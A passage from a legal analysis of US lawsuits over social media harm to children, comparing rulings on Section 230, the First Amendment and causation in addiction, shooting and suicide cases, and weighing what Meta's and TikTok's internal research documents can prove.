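Other allegations survived because they concerned something the companies had added. A location tag came from the company's own tracking of a child's phone, not from anything the child wrote. Payments and virtual gifts, which predators allegedly used to win children over, were not publishing. Kuhl also kept the claims about "friend" suggestions because, in her view, a company that described a stranger as a friend, or as someone the child might know, was adding its own message. This distinction is less convincing, because the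 recommended profile is still something a user wrote, and a suggestion with a more neutral label could introduce the child to the same stranger.

Kuhl held that Section 230 barred plaintiffs from recovering for weak age checks, private messages or disappearing posts. But she left these allegations in the complaint as background, since they might help explain why a friend suggestion was dangerous or a parental control inadequate. A jury may therefore hear about these matters even though it cannot hold the company liable for them.

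### Oakland: what the company would have to change

In November 2023, a month after Kuhl's first ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided the same question for the federal cases. The companies argued that Section 230 barred all the product claims, and the plaintiffs argued that it barred none. She rejected both positions in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). For each alleged defect, she asked whether the company could fix it without changing how it published other people's posts.

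She let many of the claims proceed. A company can improve its parental controls, check ages, make accounts easier to delete or let users limit their time without altering or removing any posts. It can also stop offering filters that alter a child's appearance. The plaintiffs alleged that children were hurt just by seeing the altered pictures of themselves, so the claim did not depend on whether the children posted them.

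Gonzalez Rogers distinguished notifications by whose content they convey. Section 230 does not cover Snap's awards for frequent use, because those are the company's own messages. An alert that somebody has liked a photo conveys third-party content, so she barred claims over the timing of such alerts, even when the alleged purpose was to promote addiction.

She also barred the claims over endless feeds and autoplay. She reasoned that giving a feed an end would necessarily require the company to publish less, as would default time limits and blocks during school hours or late at night. She distinguished limits that users could choose for themselves, because they would leave the company free to publish as much as before.

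A default limit differs little from an optional one. A girl with a one-hour limit sees the same amount whether she or the company set it. A feed that paused after 50 posts could still show the next one to anyone who asked, so it isn't obvious that the company would be publishing less. Gonzalez Rogers has a stronger argument about the night-time block, which would stop the company from delivering posts for hours at a time.

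The plaintiffs challenged the engagement objective most directly in their claims about the ranking algorithms. They argued that TikTok relied more on signals such as how long a user watched than on what a video was about, and that it did so to maximise the duration and intensity of children's use, not to select information for them. They wanted TikTok to stop what they called "automated attention farming", not to change any content.

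Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument. She found nothing in Section 230 that limits its protection to companies whose only aim is to convey information. Such a limit would remove the protection from any website that made money by publishing things to hold its users' interest. Whatever the companies intended, they pursued it through "conduct that is identical to publishing". The plaintiffs also identified no remedy except changing which posts the companies showed, when, and to whom.

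The plaintiffs in the federal case could no longer rely on the features that most people would name first as addictive, but they could still argue that Snap's awards, the lack of optional time limits and the obstacles to deleting an account had kept children hooked. The law professor Stephen Carter therefore exaggerated when he concluded in the Las Vegas Sun's *Social media is addictive but that's not a crime* that addiction had "practically vanished" from the case.

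Failure-to-warn claims might avoid this problem. A company can warn that autoplay can keep children up at night without removing or reordering any videos, so it might have to give that warning even if Section 230 protects autoplay itself. Gonzalez Rogers later ruled on the claims by states and school districts, again barring some design claims but letting the warning claims continue. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), she was sceptical of these "novel" theories and allowed them only "for now", because the litigation was at an early stage and the law was unsettled.

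But a successful warning claim would not show that ranking for watch time caused the harm. In Los Angeles, the warning claims at first fared worse than the design claims. Kuhl dismissed them in 2023 along with the other product liability claims. In March 2024 she found a negligence version inadequate but let the plaintiffs rewrite it.

Ordinary causation rules, as well as Section 230, limited the federal cases. In its *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the school districts' case proceed but excluded some injuries because third parties' acts, which the companies could not have foreseen, had broken the chain of causation between the companies and the harm.

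### Where the two judges differ

The table compares which features the two judges allowed as the basis for a claim. "Allowed" means only that Section 230 did not bar the claim at that stage.

| Feature | Gonzalez Rogers, 2023 | Kuhl, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed and autoplay | Barred | Allowed |
| Notifications | Allowed for the company's own messages, barred for alerts about users' posts | Allowed |
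| Appearance-altering filters | Allowed | Allowed |
| Poor parental controls | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak age checks | Allowed | Barred, but usable as background |
| Location tags | Barred | Allowed |
| Suggesting adult strangers to children | Barred | Allowed |
| Poor tools for reporting abuse images | Allowed | Barred |
| Disappearing posts and private messages | Barred | Barred, but usable as background |

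Some of these differences come from the precedents that bind each judge. Kuhl barred the claims over age checks because a California appeal court had done so in a 2009 case against MySpace, a decision that does not bind a federal judge. She simply disagreed with Gonzalez Rogers about reporting tools. Gonzalez Rogers had pointed out that a company could pass reports to the authorities without removing anything, but Kuhl thought the reporting system was too closely tied to decisions about removal.

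The disagreement over endless feeds is more basic. Both judges rely on *Lemmon*, but Gonzalez Rogers looks at what the company would have to change, while Kuhl looks at what allegedly hurt the user. If the 14-year-old from the earlier example sued because autoplay kept her awake until two in the morning, Kuhl would allow the claim, since any videos could have kept her up that late. Gonzalez Rogers would not, since a feed that stopped at midnight would deliver fewer videos.

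Gonzalez Rogers states that the engagement objective makes no difference under Section 230, because conduct that counts as publishing still counts as publishing when its aim is to addict users. In Kuhl's view, a company may be liable for setting out to maximise children's use and building features that do so to the point of addiction.

But Kuhl did not approve a claim against engagement-based ranking. She distinguished one precedent because the plaintiffs' claims about engagement features "do not challenge algorithms that decide what content to publish". In a 2024 ruling, she then struck the claims about recommended challenge videos. So in Los Angeles, the 14-year-old can argue that the company built an endless feed to get more of her time, but she will find it much harder to argue that the same objective injured her by putting dieting videos at the top of that feed.

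Her lawyers therefore have a legal reason to use the engagement objective only as evidence of motive, in addition to the difficulty of proving a long causal chain.

### The First Amendment

If Congress repealed Section 230, the companies could still invoke the First Amendment. They argue that a feed is an edited compilation and therefore speech, relying mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court decision that Meta cited against California's restrictions on personalised feeds.

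*Moody* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own rules about content, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. It said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

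Kuhl had rejected the compilation argument nine months before *Moody*, so she was answering the appeal court's earlier decision in the Florida case. She wrote that the decision was about platforms that removed or demoted posts because of their content. An endless scroll affects users the same way whatever the posts contain. She compared the design features to the physical material of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, not to the sonnets themselves.

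She also drew on a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court allowed householders to stop mail that they considered sexually provocative. She reasoned that children who had become addicted could not control what reached them through endless videos and notifications. The First Amendment therefore allowed liability for the addictive features "even if less content is delivered as a result". This is nearly the opposite of Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning under Section 230, under which the claim failed because it could have reduced the content delivered.

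The book comparison suits autoplay better than ranking, because ranking selects the content, which a book's paper does not do. The mail case is also an imperfect match, because the householders had asked for the mail to stop, whereas a child usually opens the app herself, at least at first. Kuhl's answer depends on proof that the child later lost control of her use.

Under *Moody*, companies have a stronger First Amendment argument when they rank posts by their own standards, for example by demoting posts that encourage self-harm, than when they use a formula that only predicts what each user will watch. Evidence that a company ranked purely for engagement could therefore weaken its First Amendment defence, even though Gonzalez Rogers gave the same purpose no weight under Section 230. But feeds often combine both kinds of ranking, and a court would then have to decide which part of the system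 injured the plaintiff.

The companies' First Amendment defence can also weaken their Section 230 defence, because if a feed is the company's own expression, it is harder to argue that it consists of information somebody else provided. A federal appeal court accepted that reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*, but the companies won in *M.P. v. Meta* and *Patterson v. Meta*. All three suits were over deaths. Kuhl's 2024 ruling came later in the same month as *Moody*, but she had already barred the claims about challenge videos under Section 230 and did not reach the First Amendment.

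### The appeal courts

On 10 April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in the state's lawsuit against the company. The decision supports plaintiffs in other courts, but it does not bind Judge Kuhl or Judge Gonzalez Rogers.

In August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the companies' appeals as premature without settling the federal question. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. To appeal earlier, Meta had to show that the ruling was conclusive and completely separate from the merits, and that an appeal after judgment would come too late to be effective. The panel found that Meta had failed on all three points.

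The Ninth Circuit held that an appeal after judgment would be enough because Section 230 is only a defence to liability. Meta relied on the statute's words about causes of action, but the panel thought Congress might have added them to cover lawsuits seeking court orders as well as those seeking damages. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling was also not conclusive, since she had said she was willing to reconsider the question.

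The panel also held that Section 230 cannot be separated from the merits. To decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, a court has to examine what the plaintiff says the company did and should have done instead.

The panel also dismissed the plaintiffs' own appeals against the parts of the rulings that favoured the companies. This left Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of endless feeds and ranking algorithms in place, but the panel did not decide whether she was right.

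The K.G.M. case may produce an answer sooner, at least for California's courts. A jury has heard the evidence, Kuhl has refused to set aside its verdict, and the companies now have a judgment they can appeal. On appeal, judges can consider whether evidence that a feature harmed a user, whatever she was watching, is enough to overcome Section 230.

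## Deaths in which an algorithm recommended the harmful content

K.G.M. could argue that Instagram's design had hurt her regardless of what she watched. A family can't easily make that argument about a child who died copying a video, or about the victims of a gunman who acted on racist propaganda. An engagement objective may explain why the child or the gunman was shown the content, but the harm visibly came from the content itself.

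This leaves the family with two risky arguments. If they blame the company for recommending the post, it can invoke Section 230. If they blame the app's addictive design instead, the company can reply that people hooked on harmless videos do not die or kill in this way.

### A choking video on a child's feed

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encourages viewers to choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued for negligence and product liability, alleging that TikTok knew its algorithm was showing the challenge to children and that several had already died. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

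The appeal judges relied on *Moody*, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. They concluded that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, then TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech, even though a user had made the video. In their view, Section 230 therefore did not cover the recommendation.

The court limited its ruling to videos that TikTok promoted without being asked. If Nylah had found the same video by searching for it, the court wrote, TikTok might have been more like a "repository" of other people's posts. The video would have been just as dangerous, so the ruling depends on how it reached her.

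But the engagement objective has almost no role in this reasoning. The Third Circuit did not have to answer *Moody*'s open question about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, because TikTok conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*. If a family in another case proved that TikTok ranked videos only by what users were predicted to watch, it might weaken its own argument, because such a feed is harder to describe as the company's speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, found that Google, Meta and TikTok had "not shown that their personalized feeds convey an expressive message", according to AEI, a think tank. His case was about a state law restricting children's feeds, but if he is right, the companies lose a First Amendment defence and plaintiffs can no longer rely on the premise of *Anderson* that a feed's recommendations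 are the company's own speech.

Paul Matey, one of the three Third Circuit judges, thought instead that Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for continuing to recommend them once it knew they could be harmful. This theory depends on what the company knew about a particular danger and hardly at all on why the company ranked posts as it did.

The privacy group EPIC approves of the result in *Anderson* but criticizes the judges' reasoning in a piece titled *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*. The EFF, a digital rights group, thinks the result is wrong too, because Congress passed Section 230 to spare online services the liability that newspapers have for the letters they print. This objection is strong because choosing which letters to print is also a newspaper's own expression, so a choice can be expressive and still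 be the kind of publishing that Section 230 protects. The Supreme Court did not resolve the question because TikTok abandoned its appeal, as Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*.

### The Charleston church shooting

In June 2015 Dylann Roof killed nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. One of them was the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whose young daughter was there. She later sued Meta as M.P. According to JURIST's *US appeals court dismisses lawsuit accusing Meta of radicalizing Charleston church shooter* (2025), she alleged that Facebook's algorithm had repeatedly shown Roof racist and extremist posts to boost engagement and profit, and that repeated exposure to such material could lead people to commit violence.

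Her complaint therefore treated the engagement objective as the first cause of the killings. It alleged that Facebook wanted engagement, that hateful posts produced it, and that the algorithm supplied more of those posts, which led Roof to kill.

In 2025, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, rejected the claim. The majority held that deciding whether and how to display other people's posts is a traditional job of publishers, whatever method they use. It compared Facebook's ranking of hateful posts to newspaper editors choosing front-page articles. Like Judge Gonzalez Rogers in the MDL, the majority gave no weight to the company's motive.

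The judges also held that M.P. would have lost on causation under South Carolina law even without Section 230, as MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting* reported. Causation is a serious obstacle for any claim of this kind, because showing how Facebook's algorithm treats users in general does not establish what it did to Roof. His victims' families would need to know which posts Facebook recommended to him, when it recommended them, and what he already believed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025).

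Courts have applied Section 230 the same way to violence on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute barred a suit by Rohingya plaintiffs who blamed Facebook posts for attacks on them and their villages in Myanmar, according to *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (Mealey's, 2026).

### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 a teenager killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and several other services.

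The families conceded that the First Amendment protected the racist posts and that Section 230 barred any claim based only on them. They argued instead that the companies had designed defective products. They said the apps addicted the shooter and the addiction isolated him, which left him especially easy to radicalise. This argument let them sue services that did not use recommendation algorithms, such as Discord and 4chan. The families blamed features such as badges, streaks and trophies for frequent users.

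The trial judge let the families' case proceed, but three of the five appeal judges dismissed it in the New York Appellate Division's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). They thought the families were really suing over racist content. They wrote that nobody could plausibly allege that the shooter would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos".

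This comparison, like Techdirt's feed of drying paint, doesn't show that the features were unnecessary. To test whether they were necessary, one would have to ask whether he would still have become a killer if the same posts had been available in an app he could put down.

The majority rejected the reasoning in *Anderson* because it would make platforms liable for every defamatory post they recommended. The majority called the issue a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition for the companies, which would win even if *Anderson* were right because the First Amendment protects a feed that is the company's own speech.

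The majority's reasoning about the engagement objective is less convincing. The families' main accusation was that the companies chose posts for the shooter to maximise his engagement. The majority took this to mean that the algorithms did not respond "solely" to what he did, so it treated the pursuit of engagement as an editorial judgement protected by *Moody*. This turned the accusation into a defence, even though a company that picks whatever a user is most likely to keep watching is following his behaviour about as closely as it can.

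Justice Henry Nowak began his dissent with quotes from the shooter, including "It's 2 in the morning" and "I'm a literal addict to my phone". He thought the companies could have made their apps less addictive without reviewing or removing any posts, for example by stopping notifications or letting users limit their time.

Nowak also thought that, even if Section 230 applied to endless feeds and autoplay, a company lost its protection when it pushed particular posts at particular people to keep them on the app, because it was helping to develop that information. Newspaper buyers can all see the same front page, but one user's feed may show puppies and another's white nationalist propaganda, without either user knowing what the other sees. This opinion comes closer than any other in these cases to treating the ranking objective itself as the company's wrong.

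### When another person's act breaks the chain

A but-for cause is not always enough for liability. The harm must also be close enough to the defendant's conduct that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible. Lawyers call this requirement proximate cause. An intervening cause happens after the defendant's conduct and helps produce the harm. If it is extraordinary enough, courts call it a superseding cause, and the defendant is not liable.

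In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a standard New York example that Nowak cited, a contractor failed to put a proper barrier around a roadworks site. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into the site and injured a worker. The contractor was still liable, whether or not it could have foreseen the seizure, because a car entering the site was the danger that a barrier should have guarded against.

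Deliberate crimes break the chain of causation more often than accidents do, but not always. A landlord who ignores a broken front door in a building with frequent burglaries may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock is there to prevent such attacks.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied these rules to the Buffalo case on 23 November 2026 and ruled for the companies by four votes to three (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). The majority upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the families had not specified which features made those services addictive. It ruled for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit on proximate cause, holding that the shooter's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It did not decide whether Section 230 protects ranking.

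Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion and speculates that Judge Caitlin Halligan changed sides late. She provided the fourth vote but wrote separately, agreeing with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged an addictive design. But the shooter had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no case in which a court had found provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She also worried that liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least" if a correlation between social media use and some users' harmful acts were enough. And the families acknowledged that the racist content was a necessary link in the causal chain.

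The families answered that the violence was foreseeable. They alleged that the shooter's addiction, age and gender had made him particularly susceptible to radicalisation. The three dissenters in the Court of Appeals thought this was enough for the case to continue. They pointed to his diary, in which he called himself an "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

The diary is good evidence of compulsive use and of harm to the shooter himself, but much weaker evidence that a company should have expected a massacre. Courts often ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Sending notifications to children at midnight is careless because they lose sleep, and mass murder is not an ordinary result of lost sleep. Sending a lonely teenager hundreds of posts about race war might well make violence foreseeable, but a claim based on that depends on the content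 of the posts. The families' best argument on foreseeability therefore weakens their argument on Section 230.

Nylah Anderson's mother has less trouble here. Nylah's attempt at the challenge was also an intervening act, but the video encouraged it, and a ten-year-old could hardly be expected to understand the danger. If TikTok knew that other children had died the same way, her death was foreseeable too.

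### Suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, reasoning that the person had chosen to die. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect people in their care, and for defendants who had caused the mental illness that led to the death.

In California, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) allows a claim over a suicide if the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse to kill themselves. New York's Court of Appeals took a similar view in *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), in which a surgeon killed himself seven months after a car crash injured his brain. The court held that a jury could treat the suicide as a result of the injury rather than as a separate cause of death.

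Suppose the 14-year-old from the earlier examples had become severely depressed after months of compulsive use and then killed herself. Under these cases, her parents would try to prove that the app caused or worsened the depression, and that the depression took away her control. They would need medical evidence for both. The company would look for signs that she was already ill, or some other event that explained the timing of her death.

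Her parents would still be in a better position than the Buffalo families, because the New York majority limited its decision to a case in which the allegedly addictive features had harmed the shooter "rather than the plaintiffs directly". Halligan had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could adequately connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. Chatbots raise similar questions about suicide, but the company's own model writes their messages.

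### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

A British coroner examined one such death without having to separate the effect of the posts from that of the algorithm. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing thousands of posts about self-harm, depression and suicide on Instagram, Pinterest and similar services. Algorithms had recommended some of the posts to her, according to Computing's *Molly Russell coroner calls for separate social media platforms*.

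In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died by harming herself while depressed and suffering "the negative effects of online content". According to the campaign group Good Law Project, he thought it would not be safe to record the death as suicide. Her family's solicitors, Leigh Day, reported in *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that he found the online material had contributed more than minimally to her death.

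Walker did not treat Molly's existing depression as an alternative explanation. He told the inquest that "what had started as a depression had become a more serious depressive illness", according to the Breck Foundation's *Molly Russell*. He said that some of the posts "romanticised acts of self-harm" and "normalised her condition". The radio station LBC reported that in October he wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the government, calling for a review of the platforms' algorithms and separate provision for adults and children.

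An American judge would have asked whether the family was complaining about the posts or the design, and might have ended the case there. Walker could consider both because an inquest establishes how somebody died and cannot decide whether anyone is liable, so he did not have to consider whether Meta had been careless or owed damages. His standard resembles the more lenient half of California's substantial factor test, but his conclusion does not settle whether the death would have happened anyway, which a California jury may also have to decide.

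The inquest is good evidence that a feed of such posts can worsen an existing illness. It is weaker evidence that the engagement objective caused the harm, because Molly might have looked for some of this material herself.

### Which theories reach the objective

The theories in these cases differ in how much they depend on what the company was trying to maximise.

| Theory | What the family blames | Does it reach the ranking objective? |
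|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as the company's own speech (*Anderson*) | Showing this video to this child | No. The claim is the same whatever TikTok was maximising |
| Knowing distribution (Judge Matey) | Recommending a video after learning that it was dangerous | No. It depends on knowledge of that danger |
| Radicalisation by ranking (*M.P.*) | Supplying hateful posts because they held attention | Yes, but the Fourth Circuit treated ranking as publishing |
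| Ranking as development of content (Justice Nowak) | Choosing posts for each user to keep him on the app | Yes, but only in a dissent |
| Addictive design (*Patterson*) | Features that left the user unable to stop | Yes, but the family must explain the death without relying on the posts |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief to New York's highest court, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), proposes a compromise. Platforms would keep their immunity for recommendation algorithms unless they contribute materially to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. They would have no immunity for harmful design decisions that a court can separate from publication. This would help a plaintiff who blames autoplay but do little for one who blames engagement-based ranking, which harms people mostly by amplifying posts.

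Even a court that accepted a claim against the objective would need evidence that the objective made a difference. An algorithm trained to maximise something else, such as how highly children rated each video afterwards, might also have shown Nylah the choking challenge. If so, TikTok's decision to recommend videos would be a cause of her death, but its decision to rank them by engagement would not. Her family would need to know what a differently trained feed would have shown her that day. The American rulings in all three cases came before trial, so no jury has had to decide that question in any of them.

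## What internal documents can prove

A company that tests its product on millions of people may already know how a different feed would have affected them. In discovery, when each side in a lawsuit hands over relevant records, the plaintiffs obtained research reports, launch decisions and staff messages from Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. Much of what the public knows about these records comes from a November 2025 brief in which Lieff Cabraser and other lawyers for the school districts quote hundreds of exhibits. The plaintiffs filed partly unsealed copies of some Meta exhibits in March 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

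The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations in the brief, and Meta says they cherry-picked them. The lawyers were opposing the companies' motion to win without a trial, so they needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to side with them. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the motion in the first district's case.

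### What the companies were aiming at

The documents most help the plaintiffs prove the first step in their argument, that the company had an engagement objective. According to Lieff Cabraser, Adam Mosseri testified about Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion to make teenagers' time spent the top goal for 2017. An internal document put the lifetime value of a user who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for any older teenager, because the youngest users stayed longest. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who is now a British MP, testified that teams earned bonuses for significantly increasing engagement.

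Larry Birnbaum's evidence may be stronger than any of these. Meta hired him as an expert on its algorithms and later withdrew him. Under questioning, he said he did not dispute that Meta's ranking systems use engagement objectives. Unlike an employee complaining to a colleague, he had no reason to exaggerate this.

TikTok's staff put the "habit moment", the point at which use becomes automatic, at about 260 videos in a user's first week. In a presentation to one brand, the company described its algorithm as making the app "very addicting". The presentation is weak evidence that the app is medically addictive, since a seller gains by exaggerating, but it does show what TikTok thought advertisers would pay for.

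The companies describe their aims differently. When a senator suggested in 2021 that Facebook's business model was to keep more people looking for longer, its head of safety, Antigone Davis, replied that this was "not actually how we build our products", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her reply is hard to reconcile with Birnbaum's answer. Google says that YouTube is a streaming service and not a social network where people catch up with friends, Legal Reader reported, but a streaming service can also try to maximise viewing time.

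Companies also change their objectives. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. A company can therefore pursue one kind of engagement at the expense of another, so a plaintiff who blames "engagement" has to specify which kind.

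Meta presented the change as good for users' well-being, but some of its employees saw problems with ranking by interactions. Lieff Cabraser quotes a slide reporting that clicks, likes, private shares and comments on Instagram were associated with sexually suggestive posts and hate speech. One employee complained that the ranking counted an angry reaction four times as much as a like, although Zuckerberg had suggested that people might use the angry reaction to show dislike for a post. These documents suggest that a ranking formula can promote posts that users don't want. However, they don't measure illness, and the harm they describe comes through other people's posts, which is the kind of harm for which Section 230 is most likely to protect Meta from liability.

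### From the goal to the feature

To find out whether a feature such as autoplay raises use, a company can run an A/B test, in which it gives the feature to a randomly chosen half of its users and compares the two halves. Because chance decides who gets autoplay, lonely teenagers and insomniacs are about equally common in both groups, and both groups draw on the same supply of posts. If the autoplay group watches for longer, autoplay is the reason. A survey would have trouble separating the effect of autoplay from the habits of people who choose to leave it on.

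With enough users, the test can detect tiny effects. If daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes across users and each group has a million people, a difference of about ten seconds a day between the two averages would be statistically significant.

Illness is much harder to detect. Suppose autoplay raised the share of girls who develop an eating disorder in a year from 1% to 1.1%, or 1,000 extra cases for every million girls. In a two-week test with a million girls in each group, the company would expect about 385 new cases without autoplay and 423 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The company also wouldn't have the diagnoses. It logs minutes and taps automatically, but diagnosing an eating disorder requires an examination, and the disorder might not appear until months after the test.

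A/B tests are the best available evidence that a feature such as autoplay increases use, but they seldom help show that the added use caused harm. They also measure averages, so a plaintiff can't assume that autoplay affected her as much as it affected the average user.

The brief attributes some large effects to design. According to a document quoted by Lieff Cabraser, Facebook's change from a newest-first feed to a ranked one led people to spend 40% more time in the app each day, although the lawyers do not explain how Facebook measured this. But ranking is also the hardest feature to sue over.

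#### Hidden like counts

Instagram's tests of hidden like counts measured users' feelings as well as use. Mosseri announced the tests, known internally as Project Daisy, in 2019. According to Lieff Cabraser, Meta's researchers concluded that hiding the counts would make users "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves". It also reduced how often teenagers and adults compared their likes with other people's, but it cut time spent by 0.29% and advertising revenue by 1%.

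Meta shelved its plan to hide like counts after tests in early 2020, then brought it back in 2021 as an optional setting. Only 3.48% of young Instagram users turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025. Instagram said publicly that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others annoying, so users should choose for themselves. The school districts' lawyers say Meta shelved the plan because it reduced engagement, and they quote an employee who described the results as "pretty negative to FB metrics".

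For somebody who uses the app for an hour a day, 0.29% is about ten seconds. Like counts did little to keep people on Instagram, so Project Daisy gives little support to the claim that features hurt children by making them stay. It fits the claim that a number displayed by Instagram makes a girl feel worse about her own photo. The engagement objective may explain the later decision to keep the counts after researchers had recommended hiding them.

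The tests still don't show that people who felt worse were ill. Meta's staff described the fall in comparisons as "statistically significant", meaning that chance alone would seldom produce such a result. The fall could still be small, and the lawyers don't give its size.

#### Safety changes that Meta refused or weakened

A company can also decide not to run a test. In 2021 a team at Meta was developing Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes. The team wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users, but managers regarded this as a "one-way door", because withdrawing the reminder later would look bad. Meta launched it as an option instead. The company had predicted that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it, and Lieff Cabraser reports that 0.45% of users adopted it.

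Meta said publicly that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, which can be true even though few teenagers set them. Meta's decision not to test the automatic version is evidence of carelessness, but it also leaves a plaintiff without the estimate she needs of how much less a girl like her would have used Instagram if the reminder had been on from the start.

Meta estimated that if it made teenagers' accounts private by default, it would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year and prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. It rejected the change in April 2020. In an internal note, its researchers argued that limits on contact would also prevent new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. The districts' lawyers say managers had asked for this justification after making the decision. Instagram has since made teenagers'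 accounts private by default.

These estimates show a company weighing children's safety against growth, which is valuable evidence in a negligence case. But they concern the harm of contact with strangers, and they don't show that scrolling until two in the morning made a girl ill.

Meta also limited how much a ranking change could worsen its safety metrics. It allowed a decline of 0.24% for teenagers but 0.1% for users in general. Birnbaum conceded only that it was "intuitively plausible" to read this as too little protection for teenagers.

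### From use to harm

Meta did a lot of research on what it called problematic use, meaning use that people feel unable to control and that disrupts their lives. The table lists the main surveys that Lieff Cabraser describes. "Low attentiveness" means using an app out of habit or without intending to.

| Year | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, with a month of data on what they did | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild |
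| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers, whom Meta planned to follow for a school year | 37% reported low attentiveness on Instagram and 28% had difficulty controlling their use |
| 2023 | 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40% of teenagers reported low attentiveness on Instagram and 20% had difficulty controlling their use |

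Meta changed its questions and surveyed a different population between 2018 and 2019, so the first two rows do not show that the problem quadrupled in a year. Meta published the 3.1% figure as an upper bound but never published the 12.5% figure. That may help prove that Meta misled the public, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem, because none of these surveys compared users with similar people who had no access to the app.

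In the 12-country survey, people with low attentiveness reported 20–25% more interference with school, work or relationships. Depression could explain both the low attentiveness and the interference. Meta objects more broadly that "social media addiction" is not a recognised diagnosis. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that Meta had made its public denials in general terms, without referring to a diagnosis.

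Other surveys asked teenagers how Instagram had affected them. A whistleblower leaked some of this research in 2021, including a line that became famous, "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". According to another, more carefully worded document, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse. This doesn't show that Instagram gave a third of all girls a new problem.

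Meta responded to the leak by releasing the slides with notes that played down the findings, and some of the researchers complained privately that the company was discrediting their work. They had reason to be annoyed, but Meta was right that self-reports can't settle causation, because a girl who says she felt worse after looking at Instagram can't observe how she would have felt that evening without it.

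Meta's data on sleep connects a feature more closely to a possible injury. Each week 43.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram opened it at least once between midnight and 4 a.m. Among those who spent at least 25 minutes on it every late night, more than a third of that use began within five minutes of a notification. That connection doesn't depend on what the posts were about. But some of these teenagers were probably awake already. Meta could have found out how many by silencing notifications for a random group and measuring how much less they used the app at night.

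#### Project Mercury

Meta came closest to testing for harm in Project Mercury. In late 2019 its researchers planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while another group carried on as usual. They would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires with data from the apps and participants' phones. They wanted to study well-being, political polarisation, news reading and social life.

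In the project's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers' summary does not specify how many people took part, how large the improvement was, or whether it was measured against their own earlier reports or against other people's. Meta called off further work after these tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

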